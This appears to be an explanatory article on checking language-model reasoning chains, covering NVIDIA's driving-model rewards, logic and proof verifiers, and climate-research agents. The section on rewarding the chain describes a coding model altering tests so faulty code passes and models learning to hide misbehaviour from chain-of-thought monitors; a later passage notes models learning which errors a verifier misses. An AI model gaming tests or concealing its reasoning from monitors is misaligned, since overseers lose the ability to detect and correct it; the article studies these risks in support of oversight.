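If four pairs score 6, 4, 4 and 2, their advantages are 2, 0, 0 and −2, and the first becomes more probable. Another term penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier version, which limits how much it can exploit flaws in the rewards.

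The consistency reward also makes chains easier to check, because a chain that is too vague for the program to interpret scores 0. The reward measures whether the movement matches the reasoning. A model can earn it by planning from the chain, or by choosing a path from the images and writing a chain that fits. The reward therefore cannot ensure that the movement faithfully follows the reasoning, although NVIDIA describes it as a way to do so.

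A validator also has to know which path the program compared with the chain. NVIDIA says it expresses paths as tokens partly for reinforcement learning, but the car follows the continuous path from the decoder. Good agreement between the chain and the tokens therefore would not by itself show that the car does what the chain describes.

### What NVIDIA's figures compare

NVIDIA summarises the results in five percentages, all from its own measurements. One is the improvement of up to 12% in open-loop path accuracy described earlier. The table lists the other four.

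| Claim | Change | What NVIDIA compared | How it measured the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning quality up 45% | 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5 | The model before and after reinforcement learning | Score from the critic model |
| Consistency up 37% | 0.62 to 0.85 | The model before and after reinforcement learning | Rule-based comparison of chain and path |
| Off-road rate down 35% | 17% to 11% of scenes | A model that outputs only paths and one that reasons first | 75 simulated scenes |
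| Close encounters down 25% | 4% to 3% of scenes | A model that outputs only paths and one that reasons first | 75 simulated scenes |

The first two figures therefore show the effect of the rewards, and the last two show the effect of reasoning. The four improvements are not all measured from the same baseline.

The 45% improvement is weak evidence of better reasoning, because the critic that measured it also supplied the reward, so training pushed the model towards chains that this critic scores highly. A different critic, or human reviewers who had not seen the labels, would provide a better test. Such a test might find problems like the one in an example NVIDIA gives of improved reasoning. Two pedestrians are about to leave the road, and the improved chain describes the car accelerating after they have cleared the path, which is a prediction worded like an observation.

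The consistency score was also a training target, so it has a similar weakness, but it is harder to inflate with good writing because the path has to match the reasoning. Both gains come from a version trained without the reward for safe paths. When NVIDIA added that reward, the reasoning score was 4.4 (a gain of 42%) and consistency was 0.83 (a gain of 34%). In return, the rate of close encounters in this comparison fell from 6.2% to 3.7%.

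The most useful result for a validator comes from a version that received only the reasoning reward. Its reasoning score also rose to 4.5, but its consistency fell from 0.62 to 0.53, meaning that the car's path matched the reasoning less often. Its average distance from the recorded path also grew, from 2.12 to 2.19 metres. A developer who checked only the text would have counted this version as a success.

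The two driving figures are averages, so they can hide cases where writing a chain makes the driving worse. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, tested this at Bosch Research with SimLingo, a different driving model. They ran it repeatedly on simulated routes, with and without the text it normally writes before acting. The text improved the driving on 14.5% of routes, worsened it on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest. They then added a small component that turns the writing on only when it is likely to help, and the success rate rose from 67% to 76%.

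### Whether to reward the chain at all

NVIDIA rewards the reasoning chain because imitation alone produced chains with invented causes and contradictions. OpenAI recommends the opposite for frontier models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include a rule that automated graders, the programs or models that score outputs during training, should not see the chain. The rule is meant to stop models from learning to evade monitors that read the chain.

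Suppose a programming model writes in its chain of thought that it will alter a test so that its faulty code passes. If a grader reads this and lowers the reward, the model can regain the reward either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Hiding the plan brings no reward if the grader sees only the code. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues more generally that a chain of thought may contain information, such as an intention to misbehave, that training discourages the model from showing in its output.

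It is uncertain how much damage a reward on the chain does in practice. OpenAI discovered that graders had accidentally seen chains during some of the training of its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assessed OpenAI's evidence that this had not made the chains less useful for monitoring, and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. This is some reassurance about accidental grading, but it is less informative about a reward like NVIDIA's, which is designed to shape what every chain contains.

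Models may become harder to monitor even without any such reward. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concluded that reinforcement learning at current scales did not appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can give a model more control over what its chain contains, and that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their chains.

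The two policies are partly compatible. OpenAI wants a reasoning chain in which a monitor might find intentions nobody anticipated, while NVIDIA wants a short account of a driving decision that fits the scene and the path. If the chain serves only as a training signal or for a live cross-check, it does not have to be faithful, and NVIDIA's rewards are a reasonable way to improve it.

The conflict returns if an investigator uses the same chain to explain a crash. The earlier car, for example, had a pedestrian ahead but braked because of a van's brake lights. If the label mentions the pedestrian, a chain that also mentions the pedestrian can get 5 points from the critic, while a chain that truthfully mentions the van would get about 2 because its reasoning does not match the label. Both chains earn the consistency reward, since the car brakes either way. The rewards therefore favour the unfaithful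 chain, even if the model has no intention to deceive. Training may also improve the driving, since a car that reacts only to brake lights will do badly when there is no van, but the investigator could not tell from the chain whether it had.

As a compromise, the model could write a working chain that no grader reads, then a short statement for grading. In a car, another 40 tokens of text would raise Alpamayo's total time to about 169 milliseconds, well over the typical limit of 100. A developer could also drop the reasoning reward and keep only the consistency reward. The program would still read the chain but would no longer favour a particular cause. NVIDIA's published comparison does not include that combination.

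Whichever rewards developers choose, they should keep some tests out of training. NVIDIA could reserve a second critic and a set of intervention tests solely for validation, and use them to compare versions of the model trained with and without the reasoning reward. The comparison would show whether the reward had changed how the model drives or only what it writes.

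## Checking each step by logic, calculation and proof

Even a model that rarely makes mistakes will often make one somewhere in a long reasoning chain. Suppose a chain has 20 steps, each step is right with probability 0.98, and errors occur independently. The probability that the whole chain is right is:

0.98²⁰ = 0.67

About a third of such chains contain an error. Now suppose a verifier catches 90% of the errors and the model repairs every error it catches. The error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the probability that the whole chain is right rises to:

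0.998²⁰ = 0.96

Real chains fit these assumptions only roughly. A later step often builds on an earlier mistake, so errors tend to cluster. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves more chains free of mistakes but puts more mistakes in the others. A verifier may miss certain errors every time, especially if it is a language model with the same weaknesses as the model that wrote the chain. A repair can also introduce a new error. The calculation counts any wrong step as a failure, although most of the false steps in the correctly answered physics problems did not affect the argument.

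The calculation also omits false alarms. A verifier that wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps would raise at least one false alarm on 64% of flawless 20-step chains, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

### Checking one step at a time

The simplest verifier is a language model that reads the whole chain of reasoning and judges whether it is sound. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, did this badly. They tested it on 50 sound chains and 50 with mistakes from each of six datasets. Without worked examples in its prompt, the model approved at least 96% of the sound chains in every dataset but caught at most 6% of the flawed ones. Its overall accuracy was therefore about 50%, no better than guessing.

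Ling and colleagues suspected that irrelevant information distracted the model. They had it number the facts in the question and cite by number the facts and earlier steps used in each reasoning step. The verifier then received one step at a time with only those premises, and its judgements improved. Language models have become much better since then, but the eight that looked for errors in the physics solutions still did only somewhat better than guessing on average.

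Later methods also check chains in pieces, but the best size for a piece depends on the text. *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that identifying the minimal premises is itself error-prone in loosely written prose, and that a sound step looks unsupported if one of its premises is missed. The method checks formal arithmetic one statement at a time and ordinary prose one paragraph at a time, using all the paragraphs that have already passed as context. It checks each piece only after the pieces it depends on, and stops at the first failure.

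### How VeriCoT uses a logic solver

In all of these methods, a language model still decides whether a step follows. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once. The formulas are in first-order logic, a formal language that can describe objects, their properties and their relations, and can express "for all" and "there exists".

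VeriCoT splits the chain into steps and keeps a growing set of established statements, which is empty at the start. It handles each step as follows:

1. Translate. A language model turns the step into a formula, using the names and relations already defined for earlier steps. If these are not enough, it defines new ones and tries again, up to three times. If it still fails, VeriCoT marks the step "untranslatable".
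2. Look for a contradiction. If the established statements rule the step out, VeriCoT marks it "contradiction".
3. Test whether the step follows. The solver combines the established statements with the opposite of the step and searches for a case in which all of them are true. If no such case exists, the step follows, and VeriCoT adds it to the established statements.
4. Find missing premises. If the step neither follows nor contradicts anything, a language model proposes premises from the question, the source document or common sense. VeriCoT translates them and discards any that conflict with the established statements. This matters because anything at all follows from contradictory premises.
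5. Test again. If the step follows with the new premises, VeriCoT accepts both. If not, it marks the step "ungrounded".

A chain of reasoning passes only if every step does. VeriCoT also lists the premises a reader must accept to accept the conclusion.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a question about whether Charlie, born in 2005, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The chain's first step is that Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, which VeriCoT finds in the question. The second is that he is at most 18 years old in 2023. This does not follow from his year of birth alone, so the language model supplies a common-sense premise:

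for every person and year: age ≤ year − year of birth

Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now follows. The third step is a rule that children aged 18 or younger who live with a parent qualify. The solver accepts this rule because it is narrower than the one in the source document, which sets the limit at under 21. The conclusion that Charlie qualifies follows from the three earlier steps.

The labels are meaningful only if the translation is exact. Feng and colleagues write that if the second step had put Charlie's age at no more than 15, the premise "at most 18" would contradict it. But the two are compatible as written, since an age of 14 satisfies both, so a solver would find the step consistent but unsupported. The right label would be "ungrounded", though VeriCoT would still reject the step unless the language model found a premise to justify it.

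### What a pass from VeriCoT is worth

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on three datasets, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the language model.

| Dataset | Type of question | Chains that passed | Right answers among chains that passed | Right answers among all chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | Deduction from a small set of facts and rules | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | Biomedicine, with abstracts of research papers | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
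| SARA | Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

A chain can pass only if VeriCoT has translated all of it, so the share of chains it could formalise is at least as high as the pass rate. That share is in fact higher, because ungrounded steps were the most common reason for failure. Most of the chains that passed relied on unstated premises. With the search for premises switched off, the pass rates were only 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%.

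Passing the check is a useful sign of a right answer in ProofWriter, whose questions already resemble logic. In BioASQ, a pass raises the chance of a right answer by only three percentage points. A rejection also means little in BioASQ, since about 80% of rejected chains still ended in a right answer. The table shows that 81.4% of all BioASQ chains had right answers, but only 21.3% both passed and had right answers. The chains rejected despite a right answer therefore made up 60.1% of all chains, out of 74.7% rejected in total.

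These figures are about answers, but VeriCoT is meant to check reasoning. A rejected chain with a right answer may contain a real flaw, as some of the physics solutions did, or VeriCoT may have failed to translate a sound step. People would have to label individual steps to find out how often each happens.

Feedback from VeriCoT can also help a model revise its reasoning. When the model received the reasons for each failure and tried again, the pass rate rose to 60.1% in ProofWriter, 33.4% in BioASQ and 25.2% in SARA. The feedback mostly helped the model write chains that pass, since the accuracy of its answers hardly changed. Accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1% in ProofWriter and rose by 0.6 points in BioASQ and 1.4 points in SARA.

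### The braking chain in numbers

The car with a pedestrian ahead shows what a solver adds in a physical setting. Suppose the chain relies on these premises:

- The car is travelling at 14 metres per second, about 50 kilometres per hour.
- The brakes take hold after a reaction time of 0.5 seconds.
- The road is dry, and on a dry road the car slows by 6 metres per second every second.
- The pedestrian is 28 metres away.

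The stopping distance is the distance the car covers during the reaction time plus the distance it needs for braking:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

= 14 × 0.5 + 14² ÷ (2 × 6) = 7 + 16.3 = 23.3 metres

The solver now looks for a case in which all the premises hold and the stopping distance is 28 metres or more. There is none, so the premises imply that the car can stop in time.

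On a wet road, where the car slows by only 4 metres per second every second, the braking distance grows to 24.5 metres and the total stopping distance to 31.5 metres. The car would still be moving at about 5 metres per second when it reached the pedestrian. But if the chain keeps the premise that the road is dry, the solver, which has no access to the cameras, receives the same formulas as before and accepts the conclusion again.

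A solver can also hide a mistake in the chain. Suppose the model mistakes the braking distance of 16.3 metres for the full stopping distance and concludes that the car can stop within 28 metres. VeriCoT tests whether a conclusion follows from everything established so far, including premises it has added itself. If it adds the reaction time, the conclusion follows and the step passes, even though the model's own reason was wrong. An engineer checking whether the model reasons correctly about stopping distances has to look at which premises VeriCoT added.

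### Proofs in Lean

Some steps are too complex for a solver to decide by itself. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) checks mathematical reasoning with Lean 4, a programming language for writing proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every part follows from the rules, so an accepted proof is valid even if an unreliable language model wrote it.

Safe first has GPT-4o write a theorem for each step. The theorem takes earlier facts as premises and the step's claim as its conclusion. In one problem, a shirt costs $14.40 after a reduction of 60%, and the chain gives the original price as $36. The theorem then has this content:

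if sale price = 14.40 and sale price = 0.4 × original price, then original price = 36

A second model, DeepSeek-Prover, tries up to 16 times to prove the theorem. Each step ends in one of four states: it needs no check, GPT-4o could not formalise it, Lean accepted a proof, or every attempt at a proof failed. A step whose proof attempts all failed may still be correct, because GPT-4o may have written the wrong theorem or the prover may have missed a proof that exists.

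Liu and colleagues ran 43,652 steps through this procedure and obtained valid Lean statements for 30,809 of them. They report this share as 72.2%, but the counts give 70.6%. The remaining steps include some that GPT-4o classified as too simple to check. The prover proved 81.2% of the statements, or 57% of all the steps. Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from chains with correct answers, compared with 40.4% of the steps whose proof failed. The difference is small because a correct step can belong to a chain that goes wrong elsewhere.

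Because single results are so noisy, Safe does not reject a chain when a proof fails. A small neural network turns the sequence of states into a score, which Safe combines with the score from a process reward model (a model trained to rate reasoning steps). It then chooses the answer with the highest combined score out of five. For Llama 3.1 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose as follows:

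| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 49.1% |
| Majority vote among five | 50.5% |
| Score from proof states only | 55.1% |
| Score from best process reward model only | 58.1% |
| Both scores combined (Safe) | 60.0% |

At least one of the five answers was right for 70.8% of the problems, so no selection method could have scored higher. Safe beat the best reward model by 3 percentage points for Llama 3.0 on a set of college-level problems, but by only 0.6 points for GPT-4o on MATH-500. For GPT-4o on the college-level problems, one reward model did slightly better than Safe.

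Proof states are useful evidence alongside a learned score, but a weaker guide to the right answer by themselves. They also take a lot of computation. Safe needed about seven proof attempts per step on average, each with a call to a language model, so it suits checks on recorded chains of reasoning better than checks in a moving car.

### Steps as lines of a program

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates a chain of reasoning into a small language that resembles a programming language. Every line has a type. A "compute" line contains a calculation, an "assume" line states a premise from the problem, a "deduce" line contains an inference made by a named rule, and a "conclude" line states the answer. Each line also lists the earlier lines it depends on.

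A program can then check much of the reasoning without a language model. It repeats the calculations, checks that no line relies on a later one, and tests the state after every step against the conditions of the problem. Some conditions apply throughout, such as a rule that a robot must never enter a blocked square, while others apply only at the end, such as reaching the target. The braking chain would need two compute lines, one for the stopping distance and one for comparing it with 28 metres.

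A language model checks the deductions and any condition that is hard to translate into code. It receives one inference at a time, with the premises and the named rule. When a check fails, the original model receives the number of the faulty step and the reason it failed, then tries again, up to five times.

The table gives results for the reasoning model Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking. In the comparison method, Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions to test its own draft.

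| Test | Without verification | Chain-of-Verification | VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 83.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| LLM-BabyBench (planning a robot's route) | 60.3% | 70.0% | 89.3% |
| CLUTRR (working out family relationships) | 36.0% | 70.3% | 70.0% |

VeryTrace had its largest lead over the comparison method on the robot route task, where a program can test every position. It had no lead on the family relationships task, where language models do most of the checking. The AIME test has only 30 problems, so the three results there correspond to 25, 26 and 27 right answers. The weaker model Llama 3.3 also improved, from 8.7% to 36.3% on the robot task, but the stronger Qwen model ran its checks, which may account for some of the gain.

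All these figures measure answers after repair. They show that the feedback was useful, but a validator would also want to know how many faulty steps VeryTrace missed and how many sound steps it rejected.

### Adding the facts a model relied on

None of these methods can tell whether the model used the premises it wrote down. Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026), in *NSF-CoT*, try to combine logic with evidence on this point. Their method translates the facts in a source text and each reasoning step into simple logical statements. It then estimates which facts the model relied on for each step by considering how the step would have changed if the facts had been different. A solver and a language model together check each step and give it three scores:

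- Groundedness: all the facts in the source, taken together, support the step.
- Validity: the facts the model relied on support the step.
- Utility: the step helps to reach the answer.

"Validity" here differs from its usual meaning because it depends on an estimate of what went on inside the model. In a text version of the van example, the source would mention a pedestrian and a van with its brake lights on, so the step "a pedestrian is in the lane" would score well on groundedness. But if the model had relied only on the van, the step would score badly on validity, because brake lights don't establish that anyone is in the lane.

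Pramanik and colleagues report that NSF-CoT outperformed three other kinds of faithfulness check on OpenBookQA, QASC and HotpotQA, which are question sets with supporting facts. Its advantage over VeriCoT depends on the quality of the estimate, which needs to be checked with the intervention tests described in a later section.

### What a verifier can learn from examples

Process reward models and other learned verifiers can check reasoning without translating it into logic. They learn from chains of reasoning in which someone has marked the mistakes. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) prove how many examples this takes under certain conditions.

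They begin with a simple verifier, which has to find the first faulty step in chains like those it learned from. Suppose training selects it from a fixed set of candidates by picking any that makes no mistake on the examples. A bad candidate, one that errs on at least a share ε of all chains, gets through m random examples without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. The chance that any bad candidate gets through is at most that probability times the number of candidates. To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have:

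m = (1/ε) × (ln(number of candidates) + ln(1/δ))

For a million candidates, an error rate of 1% and a confidence of 99%, this comes to 100 × (13.8 + 4.6), or about 1,840 marked chains. For a billion candidates, it comes to about 2,530. Balcan and colleagues also prove a version for infinite sets of candidates. The number of examples needed there grows only with the logarithm of the chains' length, so long chains are not much harder to learn from than short ones.

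The guarantee requires that one of the candidates is always right and that new chains come from the same source as the examples. The second condition fails when a model uses the verifier's feedback to try again. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 1% of faulty chains and a model submits 100 different faulty chains for the same problem. If the verifier's mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance could be higher in practice, because the model may learn which errors the verifier misses. The repair rounds in VeriCoT and VeryTrace carry the same risk wherever a language model does the checking.

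Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal, a trustable verifier. For most problems, it must reject every faulty chain of reasoning, regardless of who or what wrote it. Learning such a verifier still takes few examples if each problem has only a few correct chains, the training data contain all of them, and the number of possible steps is limited. If each problem has many correct chains and the data include only one, chosen at random, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of candidate verifiers. A million candidates could then require on the order of a million examples instead of a couple of thousand.

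Reasoning about a street scene is probably relatively hard to verify, because there are many correct ways to explain why a car should brake. A fixed format with a short list of permitted decisions and causes would reduce that variety. Even a trustable verifier is only reliable for the kind of problem it learned from, so one trained on daytime traffic is not guaranteed to be reliable at night.

### A fixed rule with judgements as premises

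Safety engineers already use a procedure in which the last step is purely mechanical. The standard ISO 13849-1 covers the parts of a machine's control system that protect people, such as a switch that stops a press when someone opens its guard. Engineers have to decide how reliable such a part must be, which the standard expresses as a required performance level from a (lowest) to e (highest). They make three judgements about the hazard:

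- Severity: would the injury be slight and reversible, or serious?
- Frequency: are people exposed seldom or briefly, or often or for a long time?
- Avoidance: could a person avoid the harm under some conditions, or hardly ever?

A diagram called a risk graph then gives the level. It amounts to a points system, with two points for a serious injury, one for frequent exposure and one for a hazard that is hard to avoid. The levels run from a, for no points, to e, for four. According to DGUV, the umbrella association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, the annex that engineers can use for this is optional, and a standard for a particular type of machine can set the level instead.

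For example, a press that could crush a hand and that a worker reaches into every few minutes gets three points for serious injury and frequent exposure. If it closes slowly enough for the worker to pull back, the level is d; otherwise, it is e. A program can add up the points without error, but the result depends on someone's judgement of how fast a person can react.

*Empirical Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment* (2025), a study from the German company Innotec, tested six models on this task, including Claude Opus, o4-mini and DeepSeek-Reasoner. It used six styles of prompt to ask each model for the level based on a description of the hazard. One set of descriptions used the language of the standard, and engineers wrote the other in their own words.

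The models did best when the prompt contained the rules of the standard. Their accuracy was then close to the maximum on the standard descriptions, and they remained reliable on the engineers' own. Prompts that asked for free step-by-step reasoning took two to ten times as long, made the results less stable and often led to levels that were too high. The models reliably identified the rare hazards at level e, where assigning too low a level would be most dangerous, only when the prompt contained the rules.

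When the models did write out their judgements of severity, frequency and avoidance, these diverged from the standard's logic. Comparing only the final levels would hide some of these errors, because a model can misjudge all three factors and still give the right level. For example, a serious but avoidable injury with rare exposure and a slight, hard-to-avoid injury with frequent exposure both score two points, which leads to level c.

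The models in this study date from 2025, and newer ones may make better judgements. Either way, it makes sense for a program to apply the risk graph and for a safety engineer to review the three judgements. *Clever Hans in the Loop?* (Iyenghar, 2025) tested an arrangement of this kind, in which experts oversaw ChatGPT's risk analysis. According to the Innotec study, the experts and ChatGPT together agreed completely with the reference results in the case studies, but there was no test on a large dataset.

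### Mistranslation and its remedies

A solver or proof checker tests formulas, so its verdict applies to the original reasoning only if the formulas mean the same thing. Some translation errors are easy to notice because the solver cannot process the resulting formulas. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) examined methods that translate a problem into logic and have a solver answer it. The two most common errors were of this kind: unexpected symbols and relations with the wrong number of terms, such as "behind(car)" in one place and "behind(car, van)" in another. These errors still hurt performance, and ordinary step-by-step reasoning gave more accurate answers than the logic-based methods in that study.

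A well-formed formula with the wrong meaning is more dangerous than a malformed one. Suppose a model misreads the shirt problem and takes $14.40 to be 60% of the original price, which would make that price $24. If the translator copies this misreading into the theorem as a premise, Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong price. A proof is therefore evidence that a step is right only if the Lean statement matches the step. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare their Lean statements with the original steps, it rated 80.9% as a good match and 18.6% as a poor one.

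One cause of this is that a translator that has read the chain may adjust the problem to fit it, for example by leaving out a condition that the chain violates. Zhong and colleagues' VeryTrace therefore uses two stages. A language model first extracts the facts and conditions from the problem without seeing the chain, and then a model translates the chain. Compared with single-stage translation, this raised accuracy from 88.4 to 94.7% on the easier robot tasks and from 86.7 to 90.0% on AIME, which is one extra problem out of 30. On family relationships, accuracy fell slightly, from 70.7 to 69.3%. The idea is sound, but there is still little evidence for it.

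VeriCoT records which words of a step correspond to which part of the formula, so a reviewer can compare them piece by piece and find errors more easily. Developers of driving models could avoid many of these errors by having the model write speeds, distances and decisions in fixed fields from the start. A program could read these fields directly, though the model might still fill them in wrongly.

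### False premises and their remedies

Perfect translation would not help with the wet road, because logic can only show what follows from the claim that the road is dry.

VeriCoT lists the premises and has another language model judge them. For a premise from a document, the judge receives the document and decides whether it supports the premise. It approved 87 to 96% of these, depending on the dataset. Common-sense premises have no source document, so the judge decides only whether each one is acceptable, and it approved 84 to 93%. If a chain relied on five common-sense premises and each independently had a 90% chance of being acceptable, all five would be acceptable only 59% of the time. The judge can also be wrong. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT cannot guarantee that either the premises or the original chain is correct.

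VeryTrace extracts facts separately, which prevents a reasoning chain from adding its own premises, but it treats everything the problem states as true. This is reasonable for a mathematics competition. In a car, however, the description of the scene comes from cameras and a perception system, and if that system misses the water on the road, the extracted facts will also be wrong.

The premises in the chain can at least be put in a form that is easy to measure. "The road is dry" matters only because it affects braking. The car travels 7 metres during the reaction time, which leaves 21 metres for braking, so it needs a deceleration of more than 14² ÷ (2 × 21), or about 4.7 m/s². The premise can then be "the road allows a deceleration of at least 5 m/s²", which is enough for the conclusion whether or not the road is dry. A separate system could estimate the grip of the tyres and reject the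 premise on a wet road that allows only 4 m/s². In climate research, a reviewer has to compare premises with datasets and their documentation instead.

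## Checking a language model's reasoning in climate research

Many datasets used in climate research come from numerical climate models. These models divide the atmosphere, oceans and land into cells and use physical equations to calculate how heat, air and water move between cells. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, research groups run the same experiments on their models and share the output. The project's sixth round, CMIP6, includes over a hundred models and petabytes of output.

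Developers propose using language models for four jobs around climate simulations: choosing data, writing and running analysis code, diagnosing how well a simulation reproduces the real climate, and summarising evidence. The language model's reasoning chain serves as a draft analysis. Its mistakes don't affect the simulation, because it doesn't replace the equations in the climate model, but they may lead people to draw wrong conclusions from the simulation.

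### How three systems divide the work

*EarthLink* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, July 2025) describes a system of cooperating language models. A scientist might ask it how much the CMIP6 models warm when carbon dioxide doubles. A planning module searches a library of earlier analyses, writes several candidate plans and merges them into one, which the scientist can correct. A second module fetches the data, converts them to a common grid and units, and writes and runs the analysis code. If the code crashes, the module tries to repair it. Separate agents (language models with a set task) then check the results for scientific accuracy and the figures for clarity. The last module takes the figures as images and writes a report from them.

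EarthLink saves successful scripts to a library and uses them as templates, which is why its developers call it self-evolving. Guo and colleagues write in one passage that every successful task enters the library, but in another that code can enter it once experts have validated the output. The difference matters because a flawed template could carry its error into every later analysis that uses it.

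*CLIMATEAGENT* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) assigns each kind of work to a specialised agent. A planning agent splits the user's request into steps, data agents download the data, and coding agents write the analysis and the report. For a study of one typhoon, the plan had ten steps, from reading the observed track to writing the final report. Before downloading, the data agents look up which variables and dates an archive currently offers, which prevents many invalid requests.

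ClimateAgent can accept a wrong script. Its data agents write eight download scripts based on different interpretations of the request, such as different regions or averaging periods, and keep the first one that runs. That script may fetch the wrong region without raising an error. A language model also checks whether the analysis code is scientifically sound, for instance whether it uses a suitable statistical test, but in the published outline of the algorithm, the system accepts any code that runs, even if it fails this check.

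Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) built ClimAgent, a system that analyses a problem, sets up a mathematical model of it, runs code and writes a report. It has 150 software tools and 30 databases, and it looks up the physical equations relevant to each step. A language model checks the mathematical model for violated conservation laws and invalid boundary conditions. The system then revises the mathematical model until it passes or reaches the limit on rounds. For policy questions, ClimAgent can make recommendations without running any code, so a reviewer has no code to re-run.

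### What their scores measure

| System | Tasks | Who scored the results | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EarthLink | 36 | Climate scientists, three per task | 16 tasks scored at least 4 out of 5 |
| ClimateAgent | 85 | GPT-4o | 8.32 out of 10, compared with 6.27 for GitHub Copilot and 3.26 for GPT-5 |
| ClimAgent | 220 or 320 | GPT-4o, with five PhD students scoring 100 solutions | 8.92 on problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 6.29 for GPT-4o alone |

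EarthLink's scientists scored its plans, its code and the figures presenting the results. Guo and colleagues equate a score of 4 with useful work by a junior researcher. EarthLink reached that score on 44% of the 36 tasks, 23 of which were basic ones, such as calculating annual means. The plans scored highest, followed by the code and then the figures. A plan in plain language is the easiest part for a reviewer to read, so a sound plan may lead the reviewer to trust weaker code.

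Guo and colleagues warn about results that are "plausibly wrong", meaning that the code runs without an error but is based on a misreading of the request. One of their tests shows how this could happen. They asked EarthLink for the equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles. With the standard regression, its values fell within the range given by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. That range is wide, so the test is lenient. Comparing each value with the published one for the same climate model would be stricter.

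When the researchers then told EarthLink to avoid the regression, it assumed that the heating effect of carbon dioxide rises in proportion to its concentration. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate was less accurate but regard the attempt as a sign of physical intuition. The assumption is wrong if taken literally, because each doubling adds roughly the same amount of heating. Suppose a climate model warms by 6 K when carbon dioxide quadruples. Quadrupling is two doublings, so the sensitivity is about 3 K. But quadrupling adds three times as much carbon dioxide as one doubling, so the proportional rule gives 2 K, which also looks reasonable.

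GPT-4o scored ClimateAgent's reports by comparing each with a reference solution. Three graduate students in atmospheric science, who also co-wrote the paper, designed the tasks. ClimateAgent produced a report for all 85 tasks, which accounts for much of its lead. On tropical cyclones, where the analysis needs an external tracking program, it scored 7.85 and GPT-5 scored 0. On drought, a simpler topic in which GPT-5 generally produced reasonable reports, ClimateAgent scored 8.57 and GPT-5 scored 7.87.

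Li and colleagues also classified the errors in 35 tasks that GPT-5 failed. Nine involved wrong assumptions about the layout of the data, and six were faulty data requests. Most of the others were syntax errors, timeouts and wrong data types. Errors like these usually stop the program, so someone notices them. When the researchers inspected the output of GPT-5 and Copilot, they also found less obvious failures, including some in which a late repair overwrote earlier parts of a script and the final code no longer carried out the intended analysis.

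Five PhD students in climate science and related fields scored 100 of ClimAgent's solutions. Their average of 8.94 was close to GPT-4o's 8.89, but two judges can have the same average and still disagree about which solutions are good. Because all the solutions came from one system, the comparison also doesn't show that GPT-4o can recognise bad work. The paper gives the number of tasks as both 220 and 320, and it reports an overall score of 8.92 although the four component scores average 8.59. The lowest component score, 7.45, is for sound assumptions and methods. Wang and colleagues leave automated checks against physical laws to future work.

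Language models often miss errors, so high scores from GPT-4o are weak evidence that an analysis is right. The scores also don't measure how many finished analyses contain a wrong result, which is what a validator most needs to know.

### Judging and summarising evidence

IPCC reports attach a confidence level to many of their conclusions, based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?* (Lu, 2025) tested whether language models assign the same levels as the IPCC's experts. Lu took 612 conclusions from the Sixth Assessment Report, hid their confidence levels, gave the models the supporting text and asked them to choose low, medium or high for each.

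| Method | Accuracy with the evidence | Accuracy without the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 66% | 57% |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-4o (general model) | 58% | 41% |
| Always choosing "high" | about 55% | about 55% |

The better reasoning model was 8 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o but still got about a third of the levels wrong. In a summary for policymakers, such an error could make a tentative finding look well established.

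In the test without evidence, the models received only the conclusion, its place in the report and the definitions of the levels. All three did worse, and Lu concludes that they made real use of the evidence. But the reasoning models lost only 7 to 9 points, which means much of their success must have come from something else. They may have picked up clues from the wording, used general knowledge of climate science or remembered the report, which was published before their training ended. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a model weighed the evidence just because it chose the right level.

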